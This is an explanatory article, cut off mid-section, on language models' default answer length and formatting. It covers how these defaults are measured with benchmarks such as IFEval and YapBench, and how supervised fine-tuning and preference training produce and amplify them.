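# Default length and formatting preferences of language models, and how they compete with instructions

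## What a default is, and when it meets an instruction

Language models used as assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have habits in how long their answers are, whether they use lists or prose, which phrases they put in bold, and whether they close by offering more help. These habits can differ widely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training these models, gives two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The first, from an early language model, is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day, and a quiet, dark bedroom. The second has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list for every day, a one-line rule of thumb and a remark about seeing a clinician. Much of the advice is the same in both, and the question doesn't specify a layout.

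A model's default on a point of style is what it tends to do when the prompt contains no instruction about that point. A model picks its words partly by chance, so the same question can produce a list one time and prose the next. A default is therefore a frequency, such as lists in 90 answers out of 100. Researchers often call this measured tendency a preference, but the term doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

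Models have more formatting defaults than a casual user would notice. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 910 questions, of which 553 came from public collections, with explicit formatting requests removed, and 357 were newly written. It recorded which of 66 formatting features each answer contained. Answers averaged about ten features, with Claude Opus 4.6 at about eight and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at about thirteen. Default length also varies between models. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) collected 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, such as a request for the capital of Australia or for a one-line shell command. Across 76 models, the typical excess over the shortest sufficient answer varied about tenfold.

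A single answer is weak evidence of a default, though, and Gao and colleagues concede that they took only one per model and question. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), which examines choices of content rather than style, counts an unusual answer as a default when a model gives it repeatedly, such as gouda in the category of cheese. Four samples were too few to distinguish a default from chance repetition, so the study used twenty. Defaults also shifted when models had to reply in JSON, a data format meant for programs, instead of ordinary chat. Any claim about a default should therefore name the model, the kind of question and the output setting.

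### Three situations

Suppose a model answers the sleep question with a bulleted list nine times out of ten.

- **No style instruction.** The user sends the question alone, and repeated answers reveal the default.
- **One instruction.** The user adds "use bullet points", which agrees with the default, or "write continuous prose without lists", which goes against it. What matters then is the instruction effect: the change in how often lists appear when the instruction joins an otherwise identical prompt.
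- **Two contradictory instructions.** The prompt asks for at least ten sentences and also for fewer than five, so that at least one request must fail.

The default is present in all of them, so the results are easy to misread. If the model answers the contradictory prompt in twelve sentences, it may have followed the first request, or it may write about twelve sentences on this question even without a length instruction.

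### How an assistant is made

Developers build an assistant in stages, and a stylistic habit could enter at any of them. They first train a base model only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A base model continues text and doesn't necessarily answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

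Supervised fine-tuning turns this into question-answering. Developers show the model example requests with good answers. Training is still next-token prediction, but usually only the answer's tokens count. The model learns to imitate the answers, including their layout, so if most examples of advice use bullet points, it learns to use them too. Lambert compares a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with a finished assistant, Tülu 3 405B, on the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model names George W. Bush and then continues into unrelated web text. Tülu 3 names him, adds one sentence giving the dates of his two terms, which nobody had asked for, and stops. Lambert rightly calls this answer concise.

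Next comes preference data: pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label for the answer that a rater preferred. Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between them:

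P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that raters would choose A in about 73 out of 100 comparisons. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a higher probability to the answers raters chose.

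The formula does not separate content from presentation. If raters pick the longer or more heavily formatted answer somewhat more often when the content is equal, the reward model can fit their choices better by scoring such answers higher. Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies, and format bias is the same kind of preference for more formatted answers.

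In the reinforcement learning stage, the assistant writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern for the whole sequence. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later shortcut, trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the score comes from a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

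Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style. One reason to expect this is that length and layout are properties of whole answers, which preference methods compare, whereas supervised fine-tuning corrects the model token by token. The preference stage is therefore a plausible cause when a model is wordy or overuses lists, but the examples in the fine-tuning data could produce the same habit, and the only way to find out which did is to compare the model before and after each stage.

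### System messages and user messages

A trained assistant receives instructions from more than one source. The system message holds the developer's standing instructions, which the user normally does not see. Lambert's example is an instruction to answer everything in the style of a pirate. The user message holds the request. Software joins the two messages into one sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each begins and ends. Because the model receives a single text, any tendency to rank the developer's part above the user's has to come from training.

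Developers do intend such a ranking. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, gives the developer's message precedence in a conflict. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) quote this rule and test whether models follow it, using pairs such as the one above, with "at least 10 sentences" in the system message and "less than 5 sentences" in the user message.

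Coding agents, in which a model edits files and runs commands over many steps, receive instructions through still more channels. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six, including tool descriptions and the instruction files that programmers keep in a project. A test of defaults should therefore keep an instruction in the same channel throughout, because the effect of changing the channel may otherwise be mistaken for a change in obedience.

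### Constraints that a program can check

A verifiable constraint is an instruction that a program can check an answer against, such as "Use fewer than 50 words." Compliance with an instruction like "Write in a funny tone" is more open to argument. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) with which testing by program became standard. It has 25 types of constraint, including word counts, an exact number of bullet points, all-lowercase text and a ban on commas. To build its 541 prompts, the team attached one to three constraints to a basic task, threw out illogical combinations, had a language model rephrase the rest and edited the results by hand.

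Even these checks can misjudge an answer. If an email must end with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, a literal comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. The loose check also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes such marks, the first line or the last line. This prevents an introductory "Sure, here it is" from causing a failure, but it can also let through an answer that is too long, because deleting a line may bring it under the limit. By the strict check, GPT-4 satisfied 83.6% of the individual constraints in late 2023, and every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts. The figures for PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, were 55.8% and 43.1%.

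Later work built on this method. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists successors such as FollowBench, ComplexBench and IFBench, which combine more constraints or more varied ones. It also notes that researchers have used verifiable rewards to train models to follow precise instructions.

A program can check whether an answer satisfies a constraint, but not whether the constraint influenced the answer. One example prompt in IFEval asks who built the first artificial ice rink, including the name, place and year, with a limit of 487 words. The sample answer uses about a dozen words, and it would very probably have been under 487 without the limit. Similarly, Gao and colleagues point out that a ban on bullet points requires a change only from a model that would otherwise have used them to answer that question. A model that never wrote lists would score 100% on the ban even if it could not understand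 the instruction.

One approach is to test only instructions that run against models' usual habits. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reverses conventions found in common fine-tuning data, for example by requesting advice on several aspects of a problem without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. Those conventions are a sensible guess at what models do by default, but a model that already tends to answer in one plain paragraph would get credit for overcoming a habit it did not have.

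Huang and colleagues came closer to observing the default. They ran coding tasks on nine model versions with the rule left out, and assigned a label when at least five of the nine behaved alike. This method produced labels for 287 of their 642 rules; the other labels come from earlier curation or have no recoverable origin. They then gave the rules to 12 models. Accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% overall and from 66.1% to 78.6% on rules against the default. Every model scored lower on those rules than it did overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. The differences look modest partly because the overall figure includes the rules against the default, which supply just over half of its verdicts. The average difference of 5.8 points therefore implies a gap of roughly 12 points between those rules and all others.

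The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. A language model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and when the researchers tried a different model as judge on a small sample, the two judges agreed only 62.1% of the time. But the gap was larger among verdicts from programs alone, averaging 13.1 points, and all 12 models again showed it. The results don't rule out that rules against the default are also harder to follow for other reasons. Huang and colleagues present the labels as descriptions of behaviour and make no claim about which part of training caused it.

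Gao and colleagues found a gap in the same direction for the formatting of ordinary answers. When they gave Qwen3.6-27B one constraint at a time, it satisfied 91.3% of the constraints that agreed with its unconstrained answer and 86.8% of those that opposed it. The model could fail even constraints that agreed with its default because the labels recorded only whether a feature was present. For example, a model that uses headings by default can still fail an instruction to use exactly three headings with particular names.

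## Measuring what a model does when the prompt says nothing about style

To measure a model's defaults, a tester sends it many requests that contain no style instruction and reports how often each feature appears in the answers. A program can do most of the counting, but the setup needs more care because several things besides the model can change the result.

### Setting up the test

A model's habits vary with the request, so the prompts should cover several types. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took 300 open-ended questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations, 50 in each of six categories such as brainstorming and information-seeking. They used a language model to remove phrases like "write in bullet points" or "in Hemingway's style", and reviewed the questions by hand.

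Even a cleaned prompt can imply a layout. The cleaned prompt "Give me Teacher's Day gift ideas" calls for a list, but "Is being a game QA tester a good job?" doesn't. An average over both kinds would partly reflect how many of each the tester included, so testers should report results separately for each type of request.

The system message should stay empty, because system messages are the main reason a chat product and the bare model can give different results. A chat website usually adds its developer's own system message, may add stored information about the user, and sets options that the user can't see. Typing test questions into the website therefore measures the product, which is appropriate for studying what its users receive. Sending the same questions through the API, which lets other people's programs use the model, gets closer to measuring the model itself.

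A model may act on a system prompt even when the tester sends none. When Borisov and colleagues sent Olmo 3.1 32B Think the prompt "1" through an API without a system message, its written reasoning repeatedly referred to a system prompt, including a sample reply that the model then copied word for word. Either software between the tester and the model had inserted a default message, or the model had reproduced one from its training. If a model's files are public, a tester can check whether the template that assembles the input adds anything. Providers also differ in how they handle blank messages, so Borisov and colleagues recommend using a written placeholder to test empty input.

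Temperature, the best-known sampling setting, controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero, the model almost always takes the most probable one. Borisov and colleagues set it to zero where they could and used the provider's setting for models that didn't allow this, including the GPT-5 family. Qiu and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and kept at least 30 usable answers per model and prompt, which is a better way to measure how often a feature appears.

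The choice of sampling method may matter less than one would expect. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to recognise which of two sampling methods had produced an answer from Llama 3.1 8B. Across six pairs of methods, it was right between 50.0% and 59.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They tested only one small model, so recording the settings is still worthwhile.

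Finally, the tester must decide how to state the uncertainty. Suppose a model uses a list in 27 of 30 answers to one prompt. The observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with that count, runs from about 74% to 97%. More answers to the same prompt would narrow this range but would not show how often the model uses lists for other prompts. The tester needs many prompts to describe a whole type of request, and an interval that accounts for the choice of prompts.

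The bootstrap can be used to calculate a confidence interval for a result. A program draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this a thousand times or more, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated results. For length, the median (the middle value) is a better summary than the mean, because a few very long answers can raise the mean a lot.

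### YapBench

Borisov and colleagues applied most of this procedure to answer length in YapBench, the benchmark they built from their 304 English short-answer prompts and published in January 2026. Sixty of the prompts are unclear or nearly empty messages, such as "help", "42" or a string of punctuation marks, where the best reply is a brief request for clarification or a simple acknowledgement. Another 126 are factual questions with a single answer, and 118 ask for one command or one line of code.

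For each prompt the team wrote a baseline: the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. If reviewers kept disagreeing about what was sufficient, the team rewrote or removed the prompt. The score for one answer is the number of characters beyond the baseline, where L is the length of the answer and B the length of the baseline:

YapScore = max(0, L − B)

For example, one prompt asks for the largest planet in the solar system. The baseline, "Jupiter", has 7 characters. The answer "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has 50, so its YapScore is 43. An answer shorter than the baseline scores zero. The count excludes the symbols that create bold type or headings and any reasoning that the provider returns separately.

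The overall score takes the median YapScore in each category and averages the three medians with equal weight:

YapIndex = (median for unclear input + median for facts + median for code) / 3

The results below are a selection from Borisov and colleagues. All figures are excess characters, and the ± value is half the width of the 95% bootstrap interval.

| Model | Unclear input | Facts | Code | YapIndex |
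|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 ± 4.8 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 ± 15.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 ± 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 ± 28.9 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 ± 22.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 ± 63.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285.0 ± 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 ± 61.5 |
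| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 ± 487.2 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, has the lowest index of the 76 entries, and GLM-4.5 has the highest, about 63 times as large. That is much more than the tenfold spread given in the paper's summary, but the tenth-lowest and tenth-highest entries differ only about sixfold. Small differences in rank mean little because the intervals can overlap almost entirely, as they do for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

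In the column for facts, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 exceed the baseline by about 50 characters, which is roughly the length added by answering in a full sentence, and few users would object to that. DeepSeek-V3.2's reply to the Jupiter question, by contrast, lists the planet's size, mass, type and most famous storm, then repeats the answer.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the most concise on unclear input, GPT-5 on facts and Grok 4 Fast on code. GPT-5 is nearly as brief as possible on facts but typically adds more than 270 extra characters when the message is unclear. Unclear messages can also produce odd responses. Given only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the element molybdenum, the angle of rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

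Models are brief on different kinds of prompts, so their ranking depends on how the index weights each category. GPT-4.1 mini has an index of 75.7, below GPT-5's 100.7. If each category counted in proportion to its number of prompts, their order would reverse, with GPT-5 at about 65 and GPT-4.1 mini at about 83. For a developer who only needs one-line commands, the code column is more useful than the index.

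The 76 entries cover 62 models, 14 of which appear twice, once with extended reasoning before the answer and once without. Reasoning made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5 (99.2 with it, 97.0 without), but Qwen-Plus rose from 267.3 to 800.3 with reasoning on, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 426.2 to 215.0. Any report of a model's default should therefore state whether reasoning was on.

Borisov and colleagues also plotted the index against release date for the 57 models with a known date, and found a weak upward trend (r = 0.21). Release date accounts for roughly 4% of the variation. If there were no trend, 57 independent models would give a correlation at least this strong about 12% of the time. The data are weak evidence that models are becoming wordier, but they do show that newer models aren't reliably briefer. The published results end with models available in late 2025, and the team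 maintains a live leaderboard for later releases.

A second measure, YapTax, is the cost of the extra tokens at the provider's price. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest YapTax, at $2.71 per 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 had the third-lowest YapIndex but ranked ninth in YapTax, at $1.39, because its tokens were expensive.

### What the score leaves out

The team acknowledges that the baselines depend on judgement. For the freezing point of water, the baseline is "0°C" in one of the paper's examples and "0" in another. This two-character difference hardly matters when the excess runs to hundreds of characters, but it is a noticeable part of GPT-5's excess of 8.5 characters on factual questions. Unclear messages require more judgement, since someone has to decide that the right response to "42" is a request for clarification rather than a joke.

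YapBench also doesn't check whether answers are correct, so "Mars" would get a perfect score of zero on the Jupiter question. The team argues that almost any assistant can answer the factual and coding prompts. That is reasonable for the core answer, but the text a model adds can still contain errors. In one of the paper's examples, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly names Mercury as the smallest planet, then adds that Pluto has a larger diameter, although the figures in the same answer show that Pluto's is about half of Mercury's. The YapScore counts that sentence only as extra length.

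The larger limitation of YapBench is its choice of requests. A model that answered everything in five words would do very well on it but badly on a request for help with a difficult letter. Borisov and colleagues plan to add a control set of tasks where detail is useful. For open-ended requests, nobody can write a convincing shortest sufficient answer, so the practical measure is length itself. Repeated answers are important because length varies even when the model and prompt stay the same. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, two answers from the same model to the same prompt differed by 486 characters on average, and answers from different models by 1,511.

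### Counting lists, headings, bold and emoji

The same setup works for formatting, without the baseline. Models usually format their answers in Markdown, a notation in which asterisks mark bold type and hash signs mark headings. Searching for these symbols gives wrong counts, because an asterisk can also mean multiplication and a hash sign can begin a comment in code. Qiu and colleagues instead used a Markdown parser, a program that identifies the structure of the text, and added a search for bullet characters that the parser misses. The parser will still miss a heading if the model puts a section title in bold instead of marking it as a heading, and will record it only as bold type.

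For each feature, two useful numbers are the share of answers that contain it and its density, such as list items per 100 words. Measuring density prevents long answers from looking more formatted merely because they have more room. Emoji need a separate count, since neither the 25 measures of Qiu and colleagues nor the six formatting elements that Sun and colleagues examined include them. A program can identify emoji by their character codes, but it should count the symbols a reader sees, because some, such as flags, consist of several codes.

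In recent measurements, models differed in how much formatting they used. *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (2026) compared six models on 25 requests for advice, with three answers to each, and found the most formatting in the answers from DeepSeek's models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested twelve models with and without an instruction to write prose, and found that GPT-5.4 used no headings, bullet points, numbered lists or bold type in either condition. The higher counts from Gao and colleagues are not directly comparable, because they counted many more features. A model that uses no formatting on one set of prompts may also use it on another.

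### Recognising a model by its habits

Researchers can also test whether models have different defaults by training a program to identify a model from its answers. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

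They then replaced all the ordinary text with the placeholder "xxx", keeping only bold, italics, headings, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks. A classifier trained on this formatting alone was still 73.1% accurate, probably because the models used these elements at different rates. Claude wrote many answers with no bold type or headings, while the other four models used them more often, and Gemini used far more italics than the rest. In lists, GPT-4o tended to bold each key point, while Claude left the items plain.

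Characteristic wording was even more revealing. With formatting and punctuation removed and the words in random order, accuracy was 88.9%. To find the characteristic phrases, the team trained a simpler classifier that gives every word and pair of words a weight for each model, then looked at the largest weights. GPT-4o's included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and Claude's included "according to" and "based on". The first token of an answer alone gave about 50% accuracy. The phrases come from 2024 models and may not apply to their successors, but the method is easy to repeat on newer models.

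In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across eight models, most of them newer, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Using only length, layout, punctuation and repetition, their classifier identified the right model 52.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Cutting off the beginnings and ends of answers and removing the formatting lowered this to 41.9%. Classifying by word choice gave 80.1% accuracy, which fell to 67.8% after the team also removed punctuation and capital letters. Much of a model's style therefore remains after the visible formatting is removed.

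High accuracy shows that models differ, but the difference may be small. A classifier can exploit a slight tendency if it is consistent enough, so these percentages don't measure how strong a habit is.

### Which defaults models share

Qiu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, using 18 models' answers to the same 279 questions (the other 21 questions had too few usable answers). For a feature that is either present or absent, they calculated how often two answers disagree (one has the feature and the other doesn't). The last column shows this rate for answers paired at random, regardless of model or question.

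| Feature | Same model, same question | Different models, same question | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 7.2% | 16.1% | 36.8% |
| Bold or italics | 7.3% | 23.5% | 32.7% |
| Heading | 8.0% | 40.4% | 50.7% |
| Stock opening ("Sure!") | 6.8% | 32.4% | 35.7% |
| Stock closing ("I hope this helps") | 10.0% | 30.4% | 32.7% |

Lists are the most widely shared of these habits. Two models answering the same question usually agree on whether to use one, and they disagree far less often than random pairs of answers do, so the question strongly influences the choice. Whether an answer begins with a stock opening such as "Sure!" depends mainly on which model wrote it. A single model is highly consistent in this, but two models answering the same question disagree almost as often as random pairs. Headings and stock closings also depend largely on the model, and bold type falls between these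 and lists.

The first column also helps in deciding how many answers to collect per question. If a model included a heading in 96 of 100 answers to a question, about 8% of pairs of those answers would differ, which is the average in the table. A few answers per question may therefore be enough to measure whether a heading or list is present, and a tester with a limited budget would do better to add questions.

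From 2024 to 2026, differences between models in their use of lists fell by 39.8%. Differences in their use of stock openings rose by 85.1% and of stock closings by 169.0%, and the average difference in length grew by 31.5%. The change for headings was too small to distinguish from zero. These figures come from 15 models, with one release per year from each of five families. All 18 models in the study are fairly small or inexpensive versions, chosen because the study needed so many answers, and Qiu and colleagues caution that larger commercial systems may behave differently.

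Related models often have similar layouts, but not always, so a default measured on one version needs checking again on the next. When Modarres and colleagues used length and layout features to tell pairs of Llama models apart, they were right only 55% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the same features, they separated Mistral-NeMo 12B from Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B, a smaller model derived from it, with 99.3% accuracy.

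## Tracing a default to the stage of training that produced it

To find which stage of training produced a default, a tester sends the same prompts to copies of the model saved after successive stages, called checkpoints, and counts how many answers from each show the default. If headings appear in 5% of answers after supervised fine-tuning and in 60% after preference training, preference training produced most of the default. Developers rarely publish checkpoints for commercial assistants, so outsiders have learned where defaults come from mostly by studying a few open models.

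### Running the prompts on every checkpoint

Many open models, such as Qwen3 8B, come only as a base model and a finished assistant. That is enough to show that training changed a habit, but not at which stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), two studies of other effects of training, used families that also include the checkpoints in between:

| Model | Public checkpoints, in order of training |
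|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | base, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | base, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B as base, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | base, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO, a final alignment stage |
| Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B as base, supervised fine-tuning, DPO |

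The developers of OLMo and Apertus also disclose their training data, so a tester who finds a jump can search the data for a cause.

Before comparing checkpoints, it helps to check which model each one was trained from. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), fine-tuning for OLMo 3 Instruct starts from a reasoning model that has already had one round of fine-tuning, so a difference from the base model could come from either round or both. The developers also made "RL-Zero" versions of OLMo 3 by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. If a habit appears in these versions, example answers from fine-tuning can't be the reason.

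Base models need a different prompt because they may not answer a bare question. Qiu and colleagues placed three example questions with answers before each real one. Base models tend to copy the layout of such examples, so the researchers used one set with formatting and one without. They treat the base results only as a point of reference and draw their conclusions from the later checkpoints, which were all prompted the same way.

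### What the open checkpoints show

Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3 and found that many of the differences in style between the two became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning. By the end of reinforcement learning, the models differed more in headings and in stock openings and closings than they had after fine-tuning, but less in how densely they used lists. These results measure only the difference between the two models, so they don't show whether either model came to use a feature more or less.

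Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, measured the frequency of one writing tic, the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints from five model families. In all five, the construction was more frequent after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. In the two families with a DPO checkpoint, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, its frequency rose further after DPO. In the preference data for those two models, preferred answers were more likely than rejected ones to contain the construction, by 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2.

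The direction is consistent, but the resulting habit is weak. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used the construction fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 in a collection of human writing and 2.4 to 8.7 in five commercial models. Something in the commercial models' training or data must have pushed the rate much higher, but the open checkpoints can't show what.

Habits learned in fine-tuning do not change predictably in later training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked behaviours that Tülu 3 models had learned from fine-tuning examples as the models went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The behaviours generally persisted, but some grew stronger and others weaker, and the paper found no simple rule for predicting which.

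A jump between checkpoints shows when a habit appeared but not what caused it, because a new stage usually changes the data, the training method and the prompts at once. Peng and colleagues say this of their own results. To establish a cause, they suggest retraining from the same starting model with the same prompts and number of updates, changing only the preference pairs that contain the construction, and repeating the run with different random seeds.

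### Habits from web text and example answers

The earliest possible source of a default is the text that a base model learns to predict. *The Last Fingerprint* points out that GitHub, Stack Overflow and many documentation sites use Markdown, and argues that base models pick up a tendency towards structured text from them. Nobody has published how much of the training text is in Markdown, so the size of this influence is unknown. Later training can remove a tendency learned from this text. For example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a few em dashes as a base model and none after tuning.

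Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the style of its example answers, which are often written by another language model. The roughly 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo 3 Instruct include answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If preference training made GPT-4 use more lists, OLMo could pick up the habit during fine-tuning, before any rater had compared two of its answers. A checkpoint comparison would then correctly place the increase at fine-tuning, although the original cause was GPT-4's preference training.

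*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such inheritance. Mistral fine-tunes this family of small models using distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's probabilities for each token. The team tried two versions of the larger model as teacher, one from before preference training and one from after it. The preference-trained teacher always gave substantially better results, and the advantage remained after the small model's own preference training. Developers therefore have a good reason to choose a teacher that already has the habits of preference training.

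The same report describes how fine-tuning examples changed how much a model wrote. The team wanted its ordinary chat models, not its separate reasoning models, to work through problems at greater length. They mixed long reasoning examples into the fine-tuning data in varying proportions, along with system prompts written for the purpose. A larger share of these examples improved scores on science and mathematics tests, but it also made the chat models reflect excessively, talk through their thoughts and go back over finished steps. In a sample answer about number bases, the model writes "Wait" twice, each time trying another approach, before it arrives at 70.

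Mistral considered this unnatural for a general chat model. The report gives no word counts for the different proportions, so it doesn't show how many examples it takes to produce the effect. But the experiment shows that fine-tuning examples can make a model wordy without a rater or reward model that favours long answers.

A model's default length depends on the training method as well as the examples. When Mistral fine-tuned its smallest reasoning model, with 3 billion parameters, in the usual way, the model became wordy and repetitive and sometimes never stopped writing. Distillation from a larger reasoning model reduced the problem. Preference training can also discourage long answers. For its chat models, Mistral automatically marked any answer stuck in an endless loop as the worse one in its pair.

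### How a small tilt becomes a large habit

Preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into something the model does nearly every time. Suppose raters compare two answers with equally good content and choose the one with a list 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits these choices perfectly scores the answer with the list higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2 points.

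Reinforcement learning then looks for the behaviour with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number λ multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. Let p₀ be the share of answers with a list before training and p the share afterwards. If lists are the only thing that affects the score, training maximizes

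0.2p − λ [p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))]

The maximum is where the derivative with respect to p equals zero, which gives

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × e^(0.2/λ)

Training multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.2/λ). With λ = 0.04, a value from an experiment described below, the factor is about 150. A model that used lists in 20% of its answers before training would use them in about 97% afterwards. With λ = 0.12, it would use them in about 57%.

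The raters in this example would still choose the answer without a list 45 times out of 100, but the trained model almost always uses a list. This happens even though the reward model is accurate, because training to maximize the score favors the answer with the slightly higher expected score every time, unless the penalty prevents it.

Real training seldom reaches this theoretical maximum, and an answer's content also affects its score, so the formula shows the direction and possible size of the change but does not forecast it. The change can also be larger than in the example, because a reward model may exaggerate the raters' preference.

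### How much of the reward was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found such exaggeration in length. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm at the time, on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains questions with human ratings, Stack uses votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model was told to write both the better and the worse answer.

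| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
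| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In the WebGPT data, raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. To find out why, researchers tracked how confident the reward models were about each training pair. On most pairs, the models gave both answers a nearly equal chance of being preferred. Their confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including when raters had preferred the shorter one. The models had apparently learned to use length as a shortcut from a fairly small number of easy pairs.

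Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other improvements by sorting answers into length groups, each spanning 20 tokens, and comparing scores before and after PPO within each group. If training had improved the content, answers of similar length should have scored higher than before. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers. More of the gain remained within the groups on Stack, which may partly reflect a length limit, since the answers there were already close to it before PPO.

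The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content altogether:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, and an answer scores highest when it is exactly that long. Models trained on this score beat the starting model about as often as those trained with a real reward model (last two rows of the table). The judges were OpenAI models standing in for human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may themselves favour longer answers.

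Length doesn't fully explain the wins, however. When the team picked the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more description.

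They also tried to remove the bias by balancing the preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where uneven data was clearly an important cause of the bias. The correlation with length fell to about zero. Answers after PPO averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with the normal PPO model. But on WebGPT the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing, at 52.6% accuracy, and on RLCD the correlation with length stayed at 0.62 even with balanced data.

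These are small models from 2023, so the shares in the table shouldn't be applied to current assistants. Later work has examined formatting as well as length and compared reward models directly with people.

### A few hundred pairs can create a format bias

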